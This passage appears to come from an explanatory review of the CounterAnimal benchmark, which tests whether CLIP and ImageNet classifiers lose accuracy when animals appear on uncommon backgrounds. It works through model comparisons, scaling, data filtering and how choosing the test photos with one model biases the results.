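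The mink shows a different problem. The selector recognised 18% of the minks on grass and none of those in water, so the drop is 18 percentage points. That is among the smaller drops, but it is as large as it could be, because a drop can never exceed the accuracy on the common group. A model that is bad at recognising an animal on any background will therefore show a small drop for it. Similarly, a model that guessed at random would have almost no drop overall, so it makes little sense to report the drop without the two accuracies used to calculate it.

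The result also depends on whether the right class must be the model's first choice, as in the figures above, or only among its top five. With the top-five measure, the selector scores 87.54% on the common group and 71.48% on the counter group, a drop of 16.06 points. So for many of the counter photos it got wrong, the right class was among its second to fifth choices.

Wang and colleagues tested models in two setups, which differ in the labels a model can choose from. In the default, "1 vs. 1000", the model chooses among all the ImageNet classes, which they argue is closer to real use, where there are a great many possible labels. In "1 vs. 20", it chooses among 20 labels picked separately for each animal. These are the labels whose text embeddings are most similar, on average, to that animal's photos in the two groups, as measured with the selector.

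Wang and colleagues included the shorter list to reduce the computation needed to test MiniGPT4 and LLaVA, two systems that connect an image encoder to a large language model. They asked these systems "What is the main object in the image?" and calculated how well each label fitted as the answer. The language model has to do a separate calculation for every label and photo, whereas a CLIP model can embed its 1,000 labels once and reuse them.

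Using only 20 labels changes little for the selector, whose drop is then 31.02 points. Most of its mistakes are evidently confusions with a few similar classes, which the short list keeps. A list without those classes could have hidden much of the drop, as removing "brown bear" would in the invented polar bear example. But because the list was chosen using the selector, it contains the labels that this particular CLIP model tends to confuse, and a different 20 might be harder for another model.

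None of these scores directly measures whether a model used the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) make this criticism of CounterAnimal in *Concept Regions Matter*. They estimated which parts of a photo a CLIP model's answer depends on by blocking the model's access to one region at a time. In one photo, the model correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that feeds in streams, by relying on the surrounding water. In another, it relied mainly on the jaguar itself but called it a cheetah. A test based on accuracy counts the ouzel as a success and the jaguar as a possible background error. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that the counter photos remained harder with the background masked out.

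### Are the common backgrounds really more common?

Wang and colleagues wanted to show that the selector's good backgrounds are common in CLIP's training data and its bad ones are rare. They used Have I Been Trained, an online tool that searches LAION-5B for images matching a text. For each animal, they took the 100 most relevant results and counted how many showed each of the two backgrounds. They didn't count cartoons, irrelevant or corrupted images, or photos with several different animals or an unclear background, so the two counts usually total far less than 100.

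The paper describes this as a study of 10 classes, but its table has 44 rows, one for every class except the common iguana. Some of the rows appear below, next to the selector's drop for the same class.

| Animal | Common background (count) | Counter background (count) | Selector's drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | Ground (30) | Water (0) | 22.09 |
| Polar bear | Snow (17) | Grass (1) | 26.71 |
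| African hunting dog | Grass (78) | Tree (3) | 21.35 |
| Water snake | Water (34) | Ground (29) | 67.65 |
| Arctic fox | Snow (23) | Grass (26) | 41.43 |
| Brambling | Grass (9) | Sky (17) | 29.08 |
| Jaguar | Water (0) | Tree (3) | 20.13 |
| Flamingo | Water (1) | Sky (0) | 24.25 |

The ostrich, the polar bear and the African hunting dog fit the authors' explanation well. But in 8 of the 44 rows, the counter background is at least as frequent as the common one. It is more frequent for the brambling, scorpion, centipede, ptarmigan, arctic fox, jaguar and beaver, and the two are tied for the mink, with one photo each.

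Two further rows don't match the dataset's backgrounds. CounterAnimal compares vultures in the sky, the supposedly common background, with vultures in trees. The check counted grass (9 of 100 results) and sky (1), but not trees. For the loggerhead turtle, it counted grass where the dataset has ground.

Without those two rows, the common background is more frequent in 34 of 42 classes, a real tendency in the direction Wang and colleagues expected. The evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the counts are tiny. In 10 of the 44 rows, the two backgrounds together appear in fewer than 10 of the 100 results, and the flamingo counts as a fit because of a single photo.

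Frequency also poorly predicts the size of the drop. The selector loses an average of 27 points in the eight classes where the counter background is at least as frequent as the other one, and 30 points in the 34 classes where it is rarer. The water snake has the largest drop, yet its two backgrounds are almost equally frequent. Trees are very rare behind African hunting dogs, but their drop is well below average.

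The search results may not represent the training data well. The 100 best matches for "polar bear" are not a random sample of polar bear photos, and if the search tool ranks typical-looking images first, the usual background would seem more common than it is. Also, the selector was trained on LAION-400M, while the tool searches LAION-5B.

Even with perfect counts, the check would only compare how often an arctic fox appears on snow and on grass. But whether grass misleads a classifier depends on what else appears on grass. The same table has 24 red foxes on grass, about as many as the 26 arctic foxes, so grass does little to tell the two apart. If snow is much rarer behind red foxes, it would be good evidence for an arctic fox, and a model could come to rely on it even though half of the arctic foxes in its training data were on grass. To test this, Wang and colleagues would have had to count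 snow behind red foxes and other similar animals too. The eight exceptions therefore undermine the description of the two groups as usual and unusual backgrounds, but they don't disprove background reliance.

Two of the exceptions also have a simpler explanation. Arctic foxes and most ptarmigans are white in winter and largely brown or grey in summer. Photos on grass will mostly show the summer coat or plumage, so the animal's appearance changes along with the background. If the selector has learned that arctic foxes are white (ImageNet also calls them "white fox"), it could fail on grass photos because of the summer coat alone.

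Each folder in CounterAnimal records the animal and the background, so other researchers can combine the photos differently. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses them to train classifiers on pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, with a different background for each animal. All the training photos of one might be on snow and all those of the other on grass. The test then includes photos with the backgrounds swapped. Because the researchers create the correlation between animal and background themselves, they know exactly how strong it is and don't need to guess which backgrounds are common on the web. But this test measures what a classifier learns from the new training photos, while the original CounterAnimal test is meant to measure what CLIP had already learned from the web.

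### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Wang and colleagues would like a larger dataset, with photos from sources other than iNaturalist, objects other than animals, and labels that don't come from ImageNet.

CounterAnimal's photos all come from iNaturalist, where people post to record what they have seen, and this affects which backgrounds appear. The photos include many animals in the hand or by the roadside, and probably fewer carefully composed portraits than the web at large. The backgrounds also depend on where and when the volunteers go out, and taking only the latest photos could favour a particular season. Photos from a nature magazine might have led to a different pair of backgrounds for the same animal.

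CounterAnimal includes only animals, which makes its results harder to generalise. An animal's behaviour, as with the vulture, or its coat often varies with the background. A coffee mug looks the same on a desk and on a lawn, so photos of mugs would come closer to changing only the background. Accuracy might drop less for mugs for this reason, or more if mugs on lawns are rarer on the web than polar bears on grass.

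ImageNet's labels make it possible to compare the two kinds of model, but the models use them differently. An ImageNet model learned the classes from labelled photos, whereas a zero-shot CLIP model depends on the class names, some of which are unusual. For example, ImageNet lists the polar bear first as "ice bear", and "water ouzel" is an old name for the bird most people now call a dipper. If few web captions use the name in the template, a CLIP model may do badly on both backgrounds.

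## How large are the drops for CLIP and ImageNet models?

Every CLIP and ImageNet model that Wang and colleagues tested on CounterAnimal was less accurate on the counter group than on the common group. CLIP models had larger drops than ImageNet models with the same backbone. The CLIP models came from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and distributes them, and the ImageNet models came from the PyTorch library. All were publicly available in early 2024, and newer models might give different results.

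Most of the backbones are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a photo into square patches and process them together. In a name such as "ViT-B/16", the letter gives the size of the network and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. The sizes, from smallest to largest, are B, L, H, G and bigG. Smaller patches give a finer view of the photo. At the usual input width of 224 pixels, a ViT-B/32 divides a photo into 49 patches and a ViT-B/16 divides it into 196.

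The accuracies below are for classification among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, averaged over the 45 animals. The table leaves out the selector model because Wang and colleagues chose the photos in a way that guaranteed its 30-point drop.

| Backbone | Training data | Common | Counter | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.84% | 64.36% | 15.48 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
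| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.94% | 48.74% | 24.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.36% | 64.24% | 16.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.03% | 70.61% | 14.42 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 83.74% | 72.69% | 11.05 |
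| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.77% | 80.55% | 10.22 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.74% | 73.13% | 12.61 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.81% | 73.32% | 13.49 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |

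### The same backbone with different training

With a ViT-B/16 backbone, the drop is 20.00 points for CLIP trained on LAION-2B, 16.52 for OpenAI's CLIP and 9.99 for the ImageNet model. With the coarser ViT-B/32, the drops are 24.20, 23.51 and 15.48 points. OpenAI's CLIP models with slightly modified ResNets drop by 23.32 points for ResNet-50 and 19.12 for ResNet-101, compared with 15.37 and 13.57 for the ImageNet versions. In every comparison, the CLIP model loses between 5.5 and 10 points more than the ImageNet model.

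The CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B is less accurate on the counter background for all 45 animals, and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 is less accurate for all but the king snake and the hyena. The size of the drop varies greatly between animals. For OpenAI's model, accuracy on polar bears falls from 100% on snow to 93.64% on grass, while accuracy on water snakes falls from 72.85% in water to 8.59% on the ground.

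Wang and colleagues give no error bars because, they say, testing a finished model involves no randomness. But the results still depend partly on which photos people happened to upload. With about 150 photos per animal in each group, an average drop is uncertain by about 2 points either way, by a rough calculation. Some of that uncertainty cancels out when two models are tested on the same photos. The differences between CLIP and ImageNet models with the same backbone are too large to be explained this way, but a difference of a point or less between two models is little evidence of a real difference.

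These comparisons hold only the architecture constant. CLIP and ImageNet models differ in the amount and source of their training data, and only the ImageNet models learned the test's classes from labelled photos. That probably helps explain why the ImageNet ViT-B/16 is about 12 points more accurate than the OpenAI and LAION-2B versions even on the common backgrounds. The ImageNet model does better on these photos, but the results can't establish whether captions, web images or something else causes CLIP's larger drop.

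The ImageNet model's higher starting accuracy also affects how to interpret its drop, and the comparison looks different in odds, as it did for the polar bear and the vulture. Based on average accuracies, the odds of a correct answer fall from the common to the counter group by a factor of 2.4 for the LAION-2B ViT-B/16, 2.1 for OpenAI's and 1.9 for the ImageNet model. For ViT-B/32, the factors are 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2. The odds still fall least for the ImageNet models, but OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is much closer to the ImageNet model than the 6.5-point difference suggests. Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the ImageNet model's smaller drop, because the DFN-2B ViT-B/16 has almost the same common accuracy and still drops by 14.42 points.

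### Larger backbones

The models trained on LAION-2B cover the most sizes, and their drops generally shrink as the image encoder grows from under 100 million parameters to nearly 2 billion. The drop is 20.00 points for B/16, 15.96 for L/14, 12.61 for H/14 and 10.61 for bigG/14. The exception is G/14, whose drop of 13.49 points is less than a point larger than that of the smaller H/14.

Some of these steps change more than the size. L/14 also has slightly smaller patches than B/16. According to their names, the OpenCLIP models from B/16 to G/14 had similar training, with 32 to 34 billion examples in batches of 79,000 to 88,000. The bigG model used batches of 160,000, so its smaller drop could come partly from the larger batches. Another version of G/14, trained on 12 billion examples in batches of 42,000, has a drop of 15.26 points. More training and larger batches therefore reduced the drop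 by nearly 2 points at the same model size.

Models that process photos in finer detail also seem to have smaller drops. ViT-B/16 has about as many parameters as ViT-B/32 but uses smaller patches, and its drop is 4.2 points smaller for LAION-2B, 7.0 for OpenAI and 5.5 for ImageNet. The selector was a ViT-B/32, which may exaggerate the CLIP drops for that backbone, but the ImageNet models show a similar difference. After OpenAI gave its ViT-L/14 some extra training on photos 336 pixels wide, the drop fell from 15.10 to 13.21 points. Finer detail may reduce a model's need for the background, or it may just help with animals that are small or partly hidden, which could be more common in the counter photos.

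Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust. This is clearly true when the drops are measured in percentage points, but much of the trend disappears when they are measured in odds. Moving to the counter photos divides the odds of a correct answer by 2.4 for B/16, 2.4 for L/14, 2.2 for H/14, 2.4 for G/14 and 2.1 for bigG/14. A model that gets more photos right in both groups will usually show a smaller drop in points, even if its odds fall by the same factor. Wang and colleagues also found a benefit of size in effective robustness, which uses a fitted line as its baseline instead of a fixed change in odds. The accuracies themselves may matter more to someone choosing a model. B/16 recognises 53% of the counter photos, and bigG/14 recognises 77%.

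A different kind of test also supports the size trend. *From What to How* (2025) measured how well CLIP models separate images of a class from distractors that share a misleading feature with it. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image of the class a higher score than a randomly chosen distractor. Larger CLIP models did consistently better, both with these distractors and with images of unrelated classes, so the improvement could again reflect better recognition in general.

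The larger LAION-400M ViT-L/14 has a smaller drop than the selector, which was trained on the same data, for 39 of the 45 animals. The exceptions are the king snake, garter snake, echidna, dung beetle, cicada and mink. For the mink, the drop grows from 18 to 48 points, although the larger model is much more accurate on both backgrounds, with 72.73% on grass and 24.51% in water. The garter snake is more worrying because accuracy rises from 67.95% to 85.90% on grass, the common background, but slips from 19.68% to 18.47% on earth.

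### More data

Increasing the training data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop only slightly, from 20.94 to 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.59 to 15.96 for ViT-L/14. The LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16 was also trained longer, on 34 billion examples instead of about 12 billion. Such small changes despite these advantages are fairly good evidence that more web data of the same kind does not solve the problem at this scale.

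Even the small improvement may be overstated. The selector was trained on LAION-400M, so the test contains photos that are difficult for a model with that training, and other LAION-400M models may share the difficulty. Wang and colleagues say they set aside LAION-400M and ViT-B/32 when judging the effects of scale, to avoid this bias. OpenAI's models, trained on 400 million pairs, can still be compared with models trained on the more than 2 billion pairs of LAION-2B. OpenAI's models have the smaller drop for B/32, B/16 and L/14, but the two datasets differ in source as well as size.

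More data helped when the starting amount was small. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 trained on 140 million DataComp pairs, about a tenth of the full set, drops 21.66 points, while the one trained on all of DataComp-1B drops 16.12. The lack of improvement between the two LAION sets therefore can't be taken as a general rule. However, the two DataComp models differ in more than the amount of data. The second also trained on 13 times as many examples in total, in much larger batches, and its common accuracy is 15 points higher.

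### Filtered data

Changing the dataset has a much larger effect than enlarging it, at least for ViT-L/14. The drop is 15.96 points with LAION-2B, 9.39 with DataComp-1B and 10.22 with DFN-2B. Wang and colleagues call the last two high-quality because they are filtered more strictly, and conclude that better data is a promising way to make CLIP models more robust.

The advantage of high-quality data is less consistent for ViT-B/16. The drops are 16.12 points with DataComp-1B and 14.42 with DFN-2B, compared with 20.00 with LAION-2B. But OpenAI's data, which Wang and colleagues don't count as high-quality, gives a drop of 16.52, about the same as DataComp-1B. Longer training doesn't explain DataComp-1B's advantage over LAION-2B, since the DataComp-1B model was trained on 13 billion examples and the LAION-2B model on 34 billion.

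The two filtered datasets also look less alike when the drops are measured in odds. For ViT-L/14, moving from the common to the counter group divides the odds by 2.1 with DataComp-1B and by 2.4 with both DFN-2B and LAION-2B, even though the DFN-2B model is much more accurate than the LAION-2B model on both groups.

Besides quality, filtering can change a dataset's size and how closely it matches ImageNet. DataComp-1B is smaller than LAION-2B, and the filters for both DataComp-1B and DFN-2B used ImageNet. CounterAnimal's labels are ImageNet classes, so a filter that favours images similar to ImageNet's would probably help on this test. The smaller drops could come from cleaner captions, a closer match to ImageNet, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same backbone on equal amounts of data from two filters, one that uses ImageNet and one that doesn't.

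With enough scale and filtering, CLIP models can have smaller drops than ImageNet models. Both filtered ViT-L/14 models drop by less than the ImageNet ViT-L/16, which has slightly larger patches. A ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B with photos 384 pixels wide has the smallest drop of any competent CLIP model in the study, 6.56 points, from 90.23% on the common group to 83.67% on the counter group. The best ImageNet model, a ConvNeXt-L, drops 7.65 points, from 89.12% to 81.47%. So ImageNet models are more robust on CounterAnimal for the matched backbones above, but not for every pair of models.

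### Other ways of scoring

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with the list of 20 labels, with every photo counted equally and, for the CLIP models only, with top-five scoring. The entries below are drops in percentage points.

| Model | Standard scoring | 20 labels | Photos counted equally | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.00 | 20.37 | 23.77 | 6.40 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.52 | 17.15 | 20.01 | 6.53 |
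| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 9.99 | 9.69 | 15.35 | – |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 24.20 | 23.82 | 27.87 | 9.25 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 23.51 | 22.92 | 24.67 | 9.99 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 15.48 | 14.26 | 20.32 | – |

The shorter list of labels hardly changes the drops. The difference between CLIP and ImageNet models grows by no more than about a point, even though a CLIP model chose the list, which could have favoured the ImageNet models.

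Counting photos equally increases all six drops, as it did the selector's. The ImageNet models' drops increase most, so the difference between OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and the ImageNet version shrinks from 8.0 points to 4.4, and the difference for ViT-B/16 shrinks from 6.5 to 4.7. The ranking stays the same, but the size of CLIP's disadvantage depends on how much weight each animal gets. Neither average is right in general, because the number of photos depends on what iNaturalist users uploaded and what the researchers kept. The ImageNet models also still do better than CLIP models with the same backbone when CLIP uses an average of 80 text templates instead of one.

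Top-five scoring makes the drops much smaller, as it did for the selector. For the LAION-2B ViT-B/16, the right class is among the top five for 91.04% of the common photos and 84.64% of the counter photos. The counter backgrounds seem to make the model pick a similar animal in close cases more often than they make the animal unrecognisable to it. Top-five scoring also removes OpenAI's advantage over LAION-2B for ViT-B/16. Without top-five scores for the ImageNet models, it isn't possible to say whether they would keep their advantage. Their drops are smaller under standard scoring, but they could also have fewer near misses that top-five scoring would count as correct.

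### Systems with a language model

Wang and colleagues also tested the two systems that include a language model, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. Using the list of 20 labels, MiniGPT-4 scored 47.99% on the common group and 39.73% on the counter group, a drop of 8.26 points. LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.06% and 30.09%, a drop of 9.97 points.

These drops are small compared with those of most CLIP models, but they aren't evidence of robustness because accuracy on common backgrounds is already so low. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on only 14 million DataComp pairs is an extreme example. Its accuracy drops by 14.26 points, compared with 22.22 points for the same backbone trained on all of DataComp-1B. But it recognises only 25.91% of the animals on common backgrounds, while the fully trained model recognises 75.96%.

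For a fair comparison, the CLIP models should also choose from 20 labels. The paper's main table lists CLIP scores from the 1,000-label test beside those of the two systems, but its appendix gives CLIP's 20-label scores. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 drops 14.26 points, from 86.38% to 72.12%, and the DataComp-1B version drops 9.67 points, from 90.13% to 80.46%.

LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel photos as its image encoder. That CLIP model scores 87.56% on the common group and 75.16% on the counter group, so it can identify most of these animals, but LLaVA-1.5 gives fewer than half as many correct answers. If the language model turned half of the correct answers into wrong ones regardless of the photo, it would also halve the drop in percentage points, but the system would depend on the background just as much. The share of correct answers lost between the common and the counter group would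 stay the same. That share is 14% for CLIP and 25% for LLaVA-1.5, so by this measure the full system does worse than its encoder.

The low scores partly reflect how the questions were asked. Accuracy was even lower when Wang and colleagues asked the systems to describe the image in detail instead of naming the main object. It fell sharply when they asked whether a particular animal was in the image, because the systems often answered yes for animals that weren't there. LLaVA-1.5 might have given better answers, and perhaps shown a larger drop, if it had been asked to choose from a written list of 20 animals.

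## Does the ranking depend on the model that chose the test photos?

The ranking depends on the selector model for most pairs of models with the same backbone. Wang and colleagues built a second version of CounterAnimal, called CounterAnimal-I, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the photos. On CounterAnimal-I, CLIP models usually have smaller drops than the matching ImageNet models.

The procedure was otherwise the same. The table gives the drops on both tests in percentage points.

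| Backbone | Training data | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 15.48 | 22.85 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M (selector for CounterAnimal) | 30.18 | 19.71 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 23.51 | 19.84 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 24.20 | 19.73 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 9.99 | 18.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 20.94 | 20.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 16.52 | 17.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 20.00 | 16.53 |
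| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 14.42 | 14.64 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet (selector for CounterAnimal-I) | 15.37 | 27.74 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 23.32 | 18.34 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 13.57 | 22.90 |
| ResNet-101 | OpenAI | 19.12 | 20.97 |

With a ViT-B/16 backbone, the ImageNet model's accuracy drops 10 points less than the LAION-2B model's on CounterAnimal but about 2 points more on CounterAnimal-I. The table has one exception to this reversal, the LAION-400M ViT-B/16, which still drops more points than the ImageNet model on CounterAnimal-I. But its odds of a correct answer fall by less, a factor of 2.5 compared with 2.9 for the ImageNet model.

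Each model that chose the test photos has the largest drop of all the models on its own test and a much smaller drop on the other. The CLIP model that chose the CounterAnimal photos drops 30.18 points on that test and 19.71 on CounterAnimal-I. The ImageNet ResNet-50 that chose the CounterAnimal-I photos drops 27.74 points on that test and 15.37 on CounterAnimal.

A model with a smaller drop can still recognise fewer of the counter photos. On CounterAnimal-I, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 still gets 66.64% of them right, compared with 52.13% for the LAION-2B version. The DFN-2B CLIP ViT-B/16 gives the clearest comparison because its accuracy on the common photos is close to the ImageNet model's on both tests. On CounterAnimal, the two are level on the common photos, but the DFN-2B model is 4.4 points behind on the counter photos. On CounterAnimal-I, the DFN-2B model is 1.7 points behind on the common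 photos and 2.1 points ahead on the counter photos.

The model that chose the photos also affects comparisons among CLIP models. With LAION-2B data, going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14 cuts the drop by 9.4 points on CounterAnimal but by only 4.2 on CounterAnimal-I. For ViT-B/16, the advantage of DataComp-1B over LAION-2B shrinks from 3.9 points on CounterAnimal to 0.3 on CounterAnimal-I. For ViT-L/14, the strictly filtered datasets keep a clear lead, with drops of 11.82 points for DataComp-1B and 11.21 for DFN-2B, compared with 15.75 for LAION-2B. The benefit of better data for ViT-L/14 is therefore better supported than the full 9.4-point benefit of size. The CLIP model that chose the CounterAnimal photos was small, so CounterAnimal may be especially hard for other small CLIP models.

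### Where the reversal comes from

The reversal comes mainly from the ImageNet models doing worse. If we exclude the two models used to choose the photos, the average drop for the other 14 ImageNet models rises from 13.9 to 21.5 points, and each model's drop increases. The average drop for the other 27 CLIP models hardly changes, from 16.6 to 15.6 points.

The two selectors' drops also change in different ways. The ResNet-50's accuracy on the common photos is about 81% on both tests, but its accuracy on the counter photos falls from 66.07% to 52.97%. The CLIP selector's counter accuracy is almost the same on both tests (36.95% and 37.61%), and its drop shrinks because its common accuracy falls from 67.13% to 57.32%. A selector can make its own drop larger by choosing common photos that are easy for it, as well as counter photos that are hard for it. The ResNet-50's common accuracy was already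 high, so it had less room to rise.

The two tests may also contain different animals, since an animal qualifies only if the selector's accuracy varies enough between backgrounds. Wang and colleagues list the backgrounds of nine animals that appear in both tests. For eight of them, the common background is the same with either selector. The exception is the whiptail, a lizard, which the CLIP model recognised best against an earth background and the ResNet-50 in water. The list therefore supports the paper's conclusion that different selectors capture "very different spurious features" only for the counter backgrounds.

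The counter background differs between CounterAnimal and CounterAnimal-I for at least six of the nine animals. For the ostrich, it is water in CounterAnimal and rock in CounterAnimal-I. For the African crocodile, it is grass in CounterAnimal and trees in CounterAnimal-I. Both tests use trees for the vulture and shrubs for the iguana. The bulbul's background may also be the same in both, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting entries is right.

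This agreement on the common backgrounds may arise because web photos and ImageNet photos show animals in similar places, so both models learned to associate the animals with those places. Or the photos on those backgrounds may be easier, for example because the animal is closer or less hidden. Neither explanation fits well with the idea that each selector's best background reflects a bias specific to its own training data.

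### Two ways to read the result

Wang and colleagues expected the reversal because LAION and ImageNet contain different photos. Models trained on them should therefore learn different spurious features, and a test built around one kind of model should be harder for that kind. On this reading, CounterAnimal reveals real weaknesses in CLIP models, and CounterAnimal-I does the same for ImageNet models. The researchers also see the reversal as a sign that their method works for different kinds of models.

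Alternatively, the selection may inflate the drop for the selector and, to a lesser extent, for models that make similar mistakes. Picking the selector's best and worst results will produce a drop for almost any selector, so finding a drop twice doesn't show which interpretation is right.

### How chance alone can produce a drop

The size of the effect is easiest to see in an invented case where the background makes no difference at all. Suppose a model's true accuracy for an animal is 60% on every background, and there are 146 photos of each, the average size of a group in CounterAnimal. The measured accuracies will still differ, because some backgrounds happen to have more of the photos that the model gets wrong. Their standard deviation is

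√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 146) ≈ 0.041, or about 4.1 percentage points.

With two backgrounds, the expected gap between the highest and lowest accuracy is 1.13 standard deviations, or 4.6 points. With five, it is 2.33 standard deviations, or 9.4 points, because each additional background is another chance of an unusually high or low result. Smaller groups would widen the gap further.

The rule of keeping only animals whose accuracy varies by more than 5 points does little to filter out chance differences. In this example, no animal has a real difference, but about 38% would pass with two backgrounds and about 90% with five. Those that pass with two backgrounds would have an average gap of about 8 points, because the rule removes the smaller gaps.

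But chance can't explain most of the CLIP selector's 30-point drop. Chance also inflates the gap much less when the real differences are large. If the true accuracies on two backgrounds are 80% and 50%, the selector will almost always rank them correctly, so the expected gap is about the same as the true gap of 30 points. The inflation is largest when several backgrounds are about equally hard or equally easy.

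### How other models inherit the selector's drop

Some photos are difficult for nearly every model because they are dark or blurred, or because a branch hides the animal's head. If the selector scores badly on a background because many such photos ended up there, other models will also score badly on it. If every model made its mistakes independently, the chance part of the drop would affect only the selector, and the chosen photos would be a fair test of the other models.

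Models of the same kind are likely to share more mistakes. To continue the invented example, suppose a second CLIP model also has a true accuracy of 60%. It correctly classifies 80% of the photos the selector got right and 30% of those the selector got wrong. Each additional photo the selector gets right then raises the second model's expected score by half a correct answer. The second model's expected gap is therefore half of the selector's 9.4 points, or 4.7 points.

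An ImageNet model with the same overall accuracy might share fewer mistakes with the selector. If it correctly classifies 68% of the photos the selector got right and 48% of those the selector got wrong, it inherits a fifth of the gap, or 1.9 points. The second CLIP model then appears 2.8 points less robust than the ImageNet model, even though neither relies on the background. With an ImageNet selector, the same numbers would make CLIP appear 2.8 points more robust.

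OpenCLIP provides a version of the CLIP selector trained for one more pass through the same data. This nearly identical model has a drop of 30.15 points on CounterAnimal, almost the same as the selector's 30.18.

### How much is selection?

On CounterAnimal, the three other CLIP models with the selector's ViT-B/32 backbone and photo size drop by an average of 23.3 points, 6.9 less than the selector. On CounterAnimal-I, where none of these four models was used to choose the photos, all four drop by between 19.6 and 19.8 points. This rough comparison suggests that about 7 points of the selector's drop on CounterAnimal come from its use in choosing the photos.

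The same comparison for the ImageNet ResNet-50 gives about 4 points. Its drop is halfway between those of the smaller ResNet-34 and the larger ResNet-101 on CounterAnimal, but 3.9 points above the midpoint on CounterAnimal-I. These estimates leave out any inflation in the related models' own drops, so they are probably lower than the full selection effect.

Inherited chance differences are probably too small to explain the reversal between other models. In the invented example, changing the selector moves the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models by less than 6 points in total, while the real comparison between the LAION-2B and ImageNet ViT-B/16 models moves by 11.9 points. Smaller groups, or a greater difference in how many mistakes the models share, could explain some of the difference between these figures, but chance would need to have a large effect on the results for many animals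 at once.

The ImageNet models provide the best evidence for the authors' reading. Even those with architectures very unlike a ResNet-50 have larger drops on CounterAnimal-I, by 8.4 points for ViT-B/16 and 5.0 for ConvNeXt-L. These models share their training data with the selector, so the data probably gave them all common weaknesses that the selected photos expose.

The evidence from the CLIP models is more mixed. If the selector had found weaknesses specific to LAION-400M, other models trained on that dataset should do clearly worse on CounterAnimal than on CounterAnimal-I. ConvNeXt-B does, with a drop about 9 points larger on CounterAnimal, but ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 each have results that differ by less than half a point between the tests. The OpenAI and LAION-2B ViT-B/32 models, which share the selector's backbone but not its dataset, have drops about 4 points larger on CounterAnimal,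 so architecture may matter as well as data.

The two readings can both be partly true, but even a weakness that comes from the training data needn't involve the background. For example, ImageNet models might have trouble with an animal seen from behind because ImageNet has few such photos. If people often photograph the animal from behind on one particular background, the selection will pick that background and the result will look like background reliance.

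### Signs of overfitting

A test overfits to the model that chose its photos when it reflects quirks of that model or of how the researchers used it. Wang and colleagues report two signs of this in CounterAnimal.

One sign that the selecting model matters comes from changing the text used for zero-shot classification. The researchers chose the photos using a single template, then retested the CLIP models with 80 templates from OpenAI, averaging the text embeddings for each class. The selecting model's accuracy drop between common and counter photos shrank from 30.18 to 23.46 points. Its accuracy barely changed on the common photos (67.13% to 66.68%) but rose on the counter photos (36.95% to 43.22%).

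Wang and colleagues infer that the procedure mainly overfitted the template rather than the CLIP model that chose the photos, but their results suggest that it overfitted both. With 80 templates, the model that chose the photos still has the largest drop of any CLIP model. Its drop is 4.4 points larger than the average for the three other ViT-B/32 models, compared with 6.9 points before, so nearly two-thirds of the excess remains.

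Overfitting to the template also matters for the comparison with ImageNet models, which don't use text. If some counter photos are hard only with one wording, they put CLIP models at a disadvantage. Using the 80 templates reduces the drop of the 27 other CLIP models by an average of 2.9 points. Some of this improvement may be unrelated to overfitting, since averaging several wordings usually gives a better description of a class. Still, the choice of wording accounts for a fair share of the difference between some CLIP and ImageNet models.

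| Backbone | CLIP training data | CLIP drop minus ImageNet drop, one template | The same with 80 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 6.7 | 1.3 |

The ImageNet models are still ahead in every row, but their lead over the two models trained on strictly filtered data is now about a point. A difference that small could easily be due to which photos were available.

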